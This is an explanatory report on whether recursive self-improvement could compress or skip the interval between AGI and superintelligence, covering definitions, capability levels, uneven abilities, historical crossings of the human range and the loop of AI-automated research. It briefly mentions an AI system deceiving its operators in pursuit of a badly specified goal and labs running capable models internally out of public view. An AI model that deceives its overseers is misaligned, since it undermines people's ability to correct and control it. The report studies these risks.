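# Whether recursive self-improvement could skip the stages between AGI and superintelligence

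## What AGI, superintelligence and skipping a stage mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches a human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far above human ability in virtually every domain. In many accounts of AI's future, AGI comes first and superintelligence some time later, with a period in between when people live alongside machines roughly as capable as themselves. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, puts that period in doubt. Human-level systems that speed up AI research might produce their successors so quickly that the period lasts only weeks, or they might do so inside a company where nobody else can see. Perhaps no system would ever be at human level. People call all three of these "skipping a stage", although they are different claims and need different evidence.

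### The basic terms

Anyone who defines AGI has to choose which human the machine must match. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses the median person as its standard. A program would meet it by doing most mental work, such as drafting a complaint to a landlord or learning an unfamiliar accounting package, about as well as an ordinary adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), instead defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. That is probably a higher bar, since the person who does a given job has usually trained for it. Such differences explain some of the disagreement among forecasters about when AGI will arrive, but Sarma and colleagues found that much disagreement remains among people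 who share a definition and look at the same data.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go, but it is not a superintelligence because it can do nothing else. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to be superhuman at virtually all tasks. By their standard, it would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would do so in a tenth of the time or less. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers instead defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The choice of definitions changes the size of the stage that AI might skip. The gap between the median person and an entire research field is large, and a system that equals human experts at everything without surpassing them would fall somewhere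 in the middle.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, which then creates a better one still. Conitzer, a computer scientist, thinks that a partial form, in which humans do some of the steps, already exists. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and this report does the same. One of Ord's examples is AI that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic that takes up much of a neural network's running time. Conitzer also tried a small version himself by asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from one short prompt, but the new model was far weaker than the system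 that trained it, so there was no better system to continue the process.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes capability grow much faster than before. The loop can also run without causing one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines the threshold as the point where the loop sustains itself, so that AI progress accelerates even if computing power and the number of human researchers stop growing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a large group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, define the term by results instead. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. At ten times the present pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks.

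Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people describe it by how long it lasts and how smoothly it goes. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, contrasts a sudden takeoff, which starts at a discrete trigger point, with the slow takeoff that the researcher Paul Christiano considers more likely. In a slow takeoff, AI gradually becomes more useful to AI research, and people might be able to intervene before it becomes dangerously capable.

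### Good's argument and where it starts

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
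4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make.

Good attached a condition to the last step, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

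The third step follows almost directly from the definition. The argument depends much more on the fourth, which Ord notes is only implicit in Good's text. The fourth step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis could be false. For example, if a 10 percent gain in one generation led to a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, every generation would improve on the last, but the total gain would never exceed about a fifth.

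The first step of Good's argument matters most for the question of skipped stages, because he begins with a machine that already surpasses every human at everything. He doesn't explain how AI gets from the level of an ordinary person to that point, which is much of the stage in dispute.

Chalmers fills the gap by dividing the argument for superintelligence into three premises. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that there will be superintelligence. Good's reasoning supports only the third premise. Chalmers needs a separate argument for the second, based on what he calls extendible methods, which their users can easily improve. If engineers reach human level through machine learning, they can presumably go further by refining the learning algorithm or training for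 longer. If they reach it by copying a human brain neuron by neuron, it is less clear how they would go further, because improving the copy only makes it more faithful to the original. Either way, human engineers could take AI from average human intelligence to beyond the best human without the machine improving itself. Chalmers uses "soon" loosely, to mean within decades, which he calls conservative.

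Three years earlier, Good (1962) had argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably buy the intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would buy "the baby Newton and better". Only then would people educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a successor. On this picture, the human-level stage spans only a few percent of a budget, and self-improvement isn't what makes it so narrow. Good gave no evidence for the percentages, and he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978. The 1965 paper changed the forecast to some time in the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong, which suggests that he misjudged how hard the early steps would be, but this doesn't affect his reasoning about what an ultraintelligent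 machine could do.

Later writers start the intelligence explosion at an earlier point than Good did. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe it as a chain of events that leads, fairly rapidly, from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Good's argument leaves out the first stretch of that chain, so it supports only part of their account.

### Four meanings of skipping a stage

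**An empty stage.** In the most literal sense, AI skips the human-level stage if no system is ever at that level. This could happen through one very large jump between two generations of models, or because abilities develop unevenly. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects and fall short mainly in generality. By the time the weakest abilities reach human level, the strongest may be far past it. Whether such a system skips the stage depends heavily on the definition. It counts as an AGI under the median-person standard, so the stage is not skipped. But if the stage requires a machine that resembles a human across all tasks, AI may never pass through it. The useful evidence would be task-by-task results for successive models, including unreleased ones, measured against one fixed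 human standard. An average score would not be enough, because it could make a system with a grandmaster's chess and a toddler's conversation look like an ordinary adult.

**A brief stage.** In this sense of skipping, human-level systems do exist, but better ones replace them before anyone can act. Whether the stage is too brief depends on who has to act. A company can stop a training run in an afternoon, while a legislature may need years to pass a law, so six months could be plenty for the company but too short for the legislature. Measuring the stage directly would take two dates: the first on which a system met a fixed standard for AGI, and the first on which one met a fixed standard for superintelligence. Nobody can have both dates until the stage is over, so forecasters have to work from indirect signs until then, such as how much AI assistance speeds up research and how long each new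 generation takes to train. Even these are hard to interpret because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes, researchers have no agreed measure of the automation of AI research.

**A hidden stage.** A laboratory could have human-level AI for some time while the public sees only weaker products, and then release something far stronger. Only the public would have skipped the stage. Chan and colleagues consider this a practical possibility, because companies use the relevant systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. They also find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover such internal use or do not specify what companies must report. Conitzer makes the same point about his own experiment, noting that an ordinary user presumably gets little computing power and has no access to the newest internal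 model. Outsiders therefore can't learn much about this kind of skip from capability tests on public models. It would help them to know how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it, and how much of the company's research AI is doing. Even the developers could miss the stage, because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, new models can surprise the people who trained them.

**A bypassed stage.** In the last meaning, superintelligence comes from a process that never needed a general human-level system to start. Chalmers observes that the recursive path "need not start at the human level", because a system far below humans overall would be enough if it could improve itself or design better successors. Programming is one skill that might make this possible. Chalmers is cautious, since humans are the clearest case of a system able to create something more intelligent than itself,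 and it is not obvious that anything less intelligent can do the same. More recently, Chan and colleagues have made the idea more plausible by arguing that companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Evidence for a bypass would be a system that excels at AI research, does poorly at much else, and still produces successors that are better in every area. Gains that stayed within programming and mathematics would count against it.

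A stage can be bypassed without being empty. In Chalmers's version, the self-improving system eventually leads to human-level AI and then to something beyond it, so the process may pass through the level it did not need to start from. A stage can also be hidden without being brief, as it would be if a company kept a human-level system to itself for two years. If the company instead published the system on the day it finished training and had a superintelligence five weeks later, the stage would be public but very brief. Self-improvement matters most to the brief and bypassed meanings, because secrecy alone can hide a stage and uneven abilities could empty one even if humans did all the research.

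### Why the length of the interval matters

A long interval between AGI and superintelligence, unlike a short one, would let people study human-level systems and write rules based on failures they had observed. Ord warns that larger jumps in capability between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of AIs of intermediate power. There is some reason to think such learning is useful. Conitzer points to several new safety failures in leading models over the past two years and is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. Some safety methods also depend on small steps. Hastings-Woodhouse argues, for instance, that using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one becomes less workable if capability jumps at an unpredictable threshold.

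Time matters more in biology than in computer security, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to recipients one at a time. They also think the time pressure could ease if AI becomes superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would give society some warning, or if it speeds up safety research as well.

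It also matters who gets the time. If a company has human-level AI for two years and the government does not know about it, only the company can use those years to prepare. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research. They also want governments to plan their responses in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

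## Whether AGI and superintelligence are separate stages

Recursive self-improvement can skip stages between AGI and superintelligence only if such stages exist. Some researchers divide the path to superintelligence into levels that come in a fixed order. Others treat machine intelligence as a continuous quantity and use "AGI" and "superintelligence" as names for two ranges with vague boundaries. Google DeepMind has published a well-known version of each view. Its co-founder Shane Legg is an author of both, so the views may be less opposed than they look.

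### Levels and thresholds

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and concludes that graded levels, like those for self-driving cars, would be more useful than another single threshold. It classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and it has six levels. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given performance, and it is either narrow or general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

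| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
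| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The paper's fifth version renames level 4 "Exceptional". A general system must meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, and it may do much better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots as Emerging, because the chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

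The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill. Most people can't translate a contract from Finnish, so a program could match the median person without being able to do it, but a Competent translator has to match the median person who can. Genewein and colleagues equate their own AGI, which performs at the level of the median human, with Competent AGI, but Competent AGI is clearly harder to reach for rare skills like this one.

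The scheme helps sort out what people mean by AGI. Some writers claimed in 2023 that chatbots were already AGIs, a usage Morris and colleagues classify as Emerging. They think that Competent fits most older definitions, and that OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to Virtuoso. Superintelligence can therefore be anywhere from one to four levels above AGI, depending on the definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that puts the two at the same level, on which AGI "can perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". Someone who uses that definition can say that AGI and superintelligence will arrive together without predicting anything different about the machines themselves.

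The levels are ordered by definition, since any system that beats 99 percent of skilled adults also beats half of them, but there may never be a system whose overall rating is Competent. If one model is Emerging and its successor is Virtuoso, no Competent general system will have come between them. Morris and colleagues allow for something like this when they warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system that learns how to learn new skills may reach the next level especially fast.

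The levels in between still matter because "Levels of AGI" predicts different problems at different levels. Expert AGI would probably displace workers in many industries but make fewer of the mistakes that weaker systems make. The paper places the most extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, mainly at Virtuoso and above. If AI went from Competent to Superhuman within a year, people would have to deal with all of these problems at about the same time.

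Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also propose five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues have no level between narrow and general. This objection seems right, and it matters for skipped stages because a system could become more general over many years but change category only once under Morris and colleagues' scheme.

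Chalmers's 2010 argument uses three thresholds instead of levels. He uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence. He calls his premises equivalence (there will be AI), extension (from AI to AI+) and amplification (from AI+ to AI++). Each holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. The whole human range from average to best lies between AI and AI+, so development would have to cross that gap quickly to skip the human-level stage.

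Chalmers supports the amplification premise with a chain of machines. If each machine can build a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeds its creator, enough steps will add up to a superintelligence. He admits that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence. If four machines score 100, 200, 300 and 400, they improve in equal steps, but on a logarithmic scale the same machines improve by less at each step, and the chain no longer meets his condition. Chalmers replies that the measure has to fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence, which is reasonable but leaves the distance from AI+ to AI++ rather vague.

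A commentary on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk on the same argument. His paper does define them, but its definition of AI++ relies on the gap between a human and a mouse. Nobody knows how to measure that gap in units that would also apply to a machine, so the definition gives only a rough idea of the size involved.

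### One continuous scale

Genewein and colleagues start from a measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who is also an author of the DeepMind report, published in 2007. To apply the Legg-Hutter measure, imagine placing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, from a coin-guessing game to a stock market. Each environment hands out rewards for doing well. The agent's score is the sum of the rewards it can expect in all of them, with more weight on the simpler environments:

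Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(μ, π)

π is the agent, and μ stands for each environment in turn. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. A program that only plays chess, even perfectly, gets a low score because chess is just one of infinitely many environments.

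The formula doesn't refer to humans. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, but no computer could run it exactly. People score somewhere below it, and nobody can say where because there is no general procedure for computing K(μ). Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the measure literally. They take from it the idea of a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence need no exact boundaries as long as they are far apart.

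Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts, a much higher standard than level 5 of Morris and colleagues, which only requires a system to outperform each person individually. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that there would be systems between AGI and their standard that match human experts across a broad set of tasks without surpassing them. They think such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but they don't name it because they don't need finer distinctions. The distinction does matter to whether AI could skip a stage, because a machine could outperform the best individual human in every field and still be far from outperforming a research field or a large company. Copying might shorten that distance, since many copies of one AGI could work together as a large group.

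A scale based on human performance also has a standard that keeps rising, because people can do more with better tools and textbooks. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare a superintelligence with experts who have only the technology of 2010. They also considered a test that counts a system as a superintelligence if adding a large group of humans to it makes almost no difference to the results. They rejected this test partly because the bar might be far higher, since humans working with a powerful AI could keep contributing something long after the AI had overtaken them on its own.

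A continuous scale can still have stages, just as water freezes at a particular temperature. For AGI to be a real stage, something about AI progress or its effects would have to change near human level, for example because AI could then replace the people who do AI research. I. J. Good's 1962 budget estimate, in which a small percentage of extra spending turns a baby into a Newton, also concerned a continuous quantity, and it made the human-level stage very short. Genewein and colleagues doubt that the arrival of AGI would be a single transformative step, and think that a series of changes might be a better description. If they are right, the order of events on the continuum still matters a great deal, but there is less reason to treat the median human as a special point on it.

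### Uneven abilities

The most serious difficulty for both views is jaggedness, the unevenness of an AI system's abilities. Genewein and colleagues expect the abilities of real systems to be jagged by human standards, even if an ideal algorithm's Legg-Hutter score rises smoothly with computing power. A single scale from less to more intelligent can't show this unevenness. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that people place narrow AI below humans on such a scale even though it beats them at its own task.

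A hypothetical AI system with five skills shows how much this can affect the interval between AGI and superintelligence. Each skill is scored in standard deviations from the human median, so the median person scores 0. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 30,000 scores +4 or higher. Every skill improves by one standard deviation a year. The threshold for AGI is 0, and the threshold for superintelligence is +4.

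| | Start | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Skill B | −1 | +3 | +7 |
| Skill C | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Skill D | +2 | +6 | +10 |
| Skill E | +3 | +7 | +11 |
| Average | 0 | +4 | +8 |

Graded by its weakest skill, the system becomes an AGI in year 4 and a superintelligence in year 8. Graded by its average skill, it is an AGI at the start and becomes a superintelligence in year 4. The interval between the two stages is four years under either method, but it begins four years earlier under the second.

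Mixing the two measures can make the interval between AGI and superintelligence disappear. Suppose people refuse to call the system an AGI until its weakest skill is at the human median, because until then they can point to something an ordinary adult does better. But they are impressed by its other abilities, so they call it a superintelligence once its average reaches +4. The system then meets both standards in year 4, even though it has improved at a steady pace throughout and has done nothing to improve itself.

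The interval can be negative. If skill A improves by only half a standard deviation a year, it reaches the human median in year 8, while the average reaches +4 after about four and a half years, so superintelligence would arrive more than three years before AGI.

All of these grading methods have some basis in the literature. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a strict form of the weakest-skill rule. A system's score in each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and it must pass a threshold in every family to reach a level. (The same scheme reserves the name AGI for systems that sustain their own improvement, which makes AGI and the start of the self-improvement loop the same event by definition.) The Legg-Hutter measure works like the average. Genewein and colleagues' informal definitions mix the rules by requiring most tasks for AGI but virtually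 all tasks for superintelligence, which lengthens the interval. Under these definitions, the interval in the example is eight years, because three of the five skills are at or above the median from the start but all five reach +4 only in year 8.

If every skill improved twice as fast, the eight years would become four, but the interval of zero would stay at zero. So even if AGI and superintelligence arrive together, we can't conclude that self-improvement was responsible without first checking which standards people applied. If the system's five skills had all started at the median, every rule would give the same four years.

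Human abilities are also uneven, but they tend to be correlated. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, or general intelligence. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the debate about AGI has largely ignored research on *g*, even though that research contains a definition of general intelligence. Because human abilities are correlated, a person's average ability helps predict how well they will do at a particular task. An adult who can draft a good legal argument, for example, can almost certainly plan a weekend trip. Chalmers warns that such connections needn't hold in artificial systems.

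Chalmers therefore gives a second version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programs might write better programs. It also needs a link between that capacity and others that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. If the link holds, an explosion in programming will bring one in reasoning, but if it doesn't, AI might become far better at programming than any human while its other abilities stay roughly where they were. Chalmers thinks a link is more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. On this version, there may be no single date on which AI becomes superintelligent, because each capacity has its own date.

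### How wide the human range is

One argument is that none of this would matter much, because AI will pass through the entire human range almost at once. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he thinks is relevant to AI, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all close together near one end, and the scale continues far beyond them. Nick Bostrom used a similar picture in *Superintelligence* (2014).

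Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, describes an argument that she calls superficially plausible. The brains of the least and most intelligent people are almost identical in design, the argument goes, so human-level intelligence must be a very narrow band among all possible levels. AI development will probably cross that band so quickly that AI "will be superhuman before you notice it's nearly human."

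This predicts how long machines take to go from matching a poor human performer to surpassing the best. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has checked this prediction for several skills.

Chess is the best-documented case. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, the level of a beginner. In 2006, 49 years later, the program Rybka reached 2902, above the human record as of 2020, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. At an even pace, going from an average player's 1500 to the human record would have taken more than 30 of those years. The 1957 rating comes from a graph without a source, so the total could be off by some years, but an error of decades seems unlikely. The first complete chess program apparently already played at beginner level, so programs passed through the range below humans in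 almost no time and then took about half a century to cross the human range. This is roughly the reverse of what Yudkowsky's picture suggests.

Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human skill. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and that AlphaGo reached the top of the range in 2017. But Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that programs went from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol in about six months. So a long crossing can still end suddenly, and someone who started paying attention only when programs reached the professional level would have seen something close to a skipped stage.

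The time programs took to move through the range of human skill varies widely across other games. AI Impacts gives about twenty years for the video game StarCraft, from beginner to high professional level. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* estimates around forty years for checkers, from respectable amateur to world class. A program took only two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beyond the best on the quiz show Jeopardy, though AI Impacts would expect the full range to take at least a decade.

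Programs crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) examined a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained people, the researchers and some of their friends, had a median score of 81 percent. A program beat this in 2012 with about 85 percent, and another program overtook a trained human's score of about 95 percent in 2015. The range crossed in those three years was probably narrow, because the "trained human" was the better of two people who had practised on only a few hundred images. Machines would have overtaken chess players much earlier too if the players had stopped after a few hundred practice positions.

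Mathematics offers newer evidence. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots as still Emerging at mathematics, meaning about as good as an unskilled adult. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best AI system solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch had corrected the problems in between, but the corrections alone can hardly explain such a large change.

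AI therefore took about three years to go from the level of an unskilled adult to solving nearly everything on a test that most mathematicians would find extremely hard. This doesn't show that AI has passed the best mathematicians, because benchmark problems come already stated and with known answers, whereas mathematicians also have to choose which problems are worth working on. But AI has begun to go beyond such tests. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check.

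The record is evidence against the idea that machines cross the human range in days or weeks, but it doesn't support a general rule of several decades either. Recent crossings may have been faster partly because computing power is growing faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power one dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, which compounds to a factor of about 400 million over the 49 years that chess took. The computing power behind the largest AI training runs has grown by a factor of about four a year over the past decade, because companies are also spending far more. At that rate, the same increase takes only about 14 years. This comparison is crude, because better algorithms helped in both cases. Still, anyone who uses the chess figure to predict how long AGI would stay near human level should probably shorten it considerably.

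The range of human ability in single skills may not reflect the range in general ability. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games, and that training may widen the human range in games more than in general intelligence. In the online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, one contributor says that differences between people look bigger in things only humans do, such as writing fiction or programming, than in things animals also do, such as finding a way through a maze. If so, the width of the human range depends on the task, and Yudkowsky's scale and the chess ratings could both be accurate for different tasks.

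A chess program also improves only at chess. General models learn many skills in the same training run, so several skills might cross the human range together, or one might lag far behind. In the example with five skills, each skill takes four years to get from the human median to +4, but the strongest reaches +4 in year 1 and the weakest in year 8. Anybody who timed a single skill would get four years and miss the seven years when the system is superhuman at some skills but not others.

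AI Impacts thinks the similarity of human brains proves little about how widely human intelligence varies. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in intelligence whether or not brains were difficult to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't mean that adding a random part would make it better. A brain-dead person's brain is also very similar in structure to a living person's, and nobody would infer that it is easy to get from one to the other. AI Impacts also cites a 1957 finding by William Shockley that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. This suggests a wide range, though some of the difference may come from training or motivation.

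People did the research behind AI's older crossings of the human range, and most of the research behind the newer ones. AI Impacts notes that recursive self-improvement might make the next crossing much faster, although the width of the human range compared with the range below it should still be informative. The historical times are therefore best read as an indication of how long the human-level stage would last if the pace of research did not change.

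### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 people had an actual system to argue about, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the day OpenAI began to release it, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI on unfamiliar problems, published two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The ARC-AGI-3 test places the player in game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all the environments. The best AI system had scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March, and Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30 percent in July.

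Astra scored 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and The Next Web (2026) objected in a headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. *AGI has arrived* (2026), in the newspaper Expansión, reports that by 7 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, had also disputed that Astra was AGI.

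Morris and colleagues want a definition of AGI to depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it that way, which seems to favour counting the 99.9 percent score. But they also want tests to reflect how systems perform in practice. For example, they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in most people's hands, because it was so hard to write good prompts for it. A harness that manages a model's memory is a little like a notebook. A person who keeps notes during an exam still passes it themselves, but we would want to know whether everyone else could keep notes too. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the people in the comparison should have tools to help them.

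Agreeing on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score wouldn't settle the dispute, because ARC-AGI-3 is only one test. Showing that a system is a Competent AGI would require comparing it with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, has argued that a high benchmark score may show only skill, which developers can produce with enough training data, rather than intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar environments to make it harder to raise scores this way, but it can't rule out that Astra is much worse at other kinds of unfamiliar problem.

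Marcus's own 2022 definition of AGI requires flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. He proposed five tasks as a test, including understanding a film, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Astra could get full marks on ARC-AGI-3 under either harness and still fail most of these tasks. Morris and colleagues would exclude the cooking task because they don't require physical abilities, so a system might meet their standard but not Marcus's.

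Nobody has the authority to choose between the competing definitions of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the levels scheme with making it harder to move the goalposts, because it replaces a yes-or-no question with a range of answers, but notes that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. The start of the interval between AGI and superintelligence is therefore already in dispute. If a system that everyone accepted as a superintelligence appeared in September 2028, someone who had accepted Astra as AGI would say that the interval had lasted two years, while someone who had rejected every model until then would say that AI had skipped the AGI stage. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score went from 0.5 percent to a disputed result in about six months, so people may well still be arguing about one model when its successor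 comes out.

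## How AI research by AI can speed itself up

How soon a developer can release a new model depends partly on how fast it can do the research. With recursive self-improvement, each successor could take less time than the last, or the gains could shrink until self-improvement makes little difference. The outcome depends on whether each generation adds enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

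### One turn of the loop

Suppose an AI system can do everything that a company's research staff do. One turn of the loop then goes roughly like this:

1. The system proposes a change, such as a new way to filter training data. It writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares them.
2. It combines the changes that worked and uses them to train a successor.
3. The successor is better at research, cheaper to run, or both.
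4. The company puts the successor to work as a researcher. More research now gets done on the same chips, so the next round of changes takes less time.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) distinguish two kinds of improvement at the third step. An efficiency improvement lets a new system use less computing power to do what the old one did, and a capability improvement lets it do something new or do the same things better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 was a more capable model. Developers can often turn one kind into the other. If they find a way to halve the cost of training, they can train the same model for half the price or a larger model for the old price.

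The fourth step could add a great deal of research effort, because training a leading system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used for training could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computing to do what an expert does in one second of thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until the systems became more efficient.

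Feedback loops like this are common in technology. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips, but this hasn't caused an explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be different because AI could take over a growing share of the work, so that each advance speeds up more of the process. The speedup depends heavily on that share. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only twice as fast, but if AI did 95 percent, it would go 20 times as fast.

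The loop doesn't have to run through better code. Genewein and colleagues describe three forms, which they compare to the ways in which humans became more capable:

- **Genetic.** AI improves the designs of later systems, including their architecture, their training algorithms and the chips they run on. Developers can rewrite a program much faster than evolution can change a genome, so this form may matter more for AI than it has for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared.
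- **Memetic.** AI produces data that makes later systems more capable, as human culture does with textbooks and tools. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go this way while its design stayed fixed. It used a neural network to guide its search for good moves, then trained the network on what the search found, which made the next search better.
- **Cooperative.** A group of AI systems divides up its work, and specialisation saves resources that the group can use to grow and specialise further. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this will matter for AI, because present-day groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel and their specialisation is often superficial.

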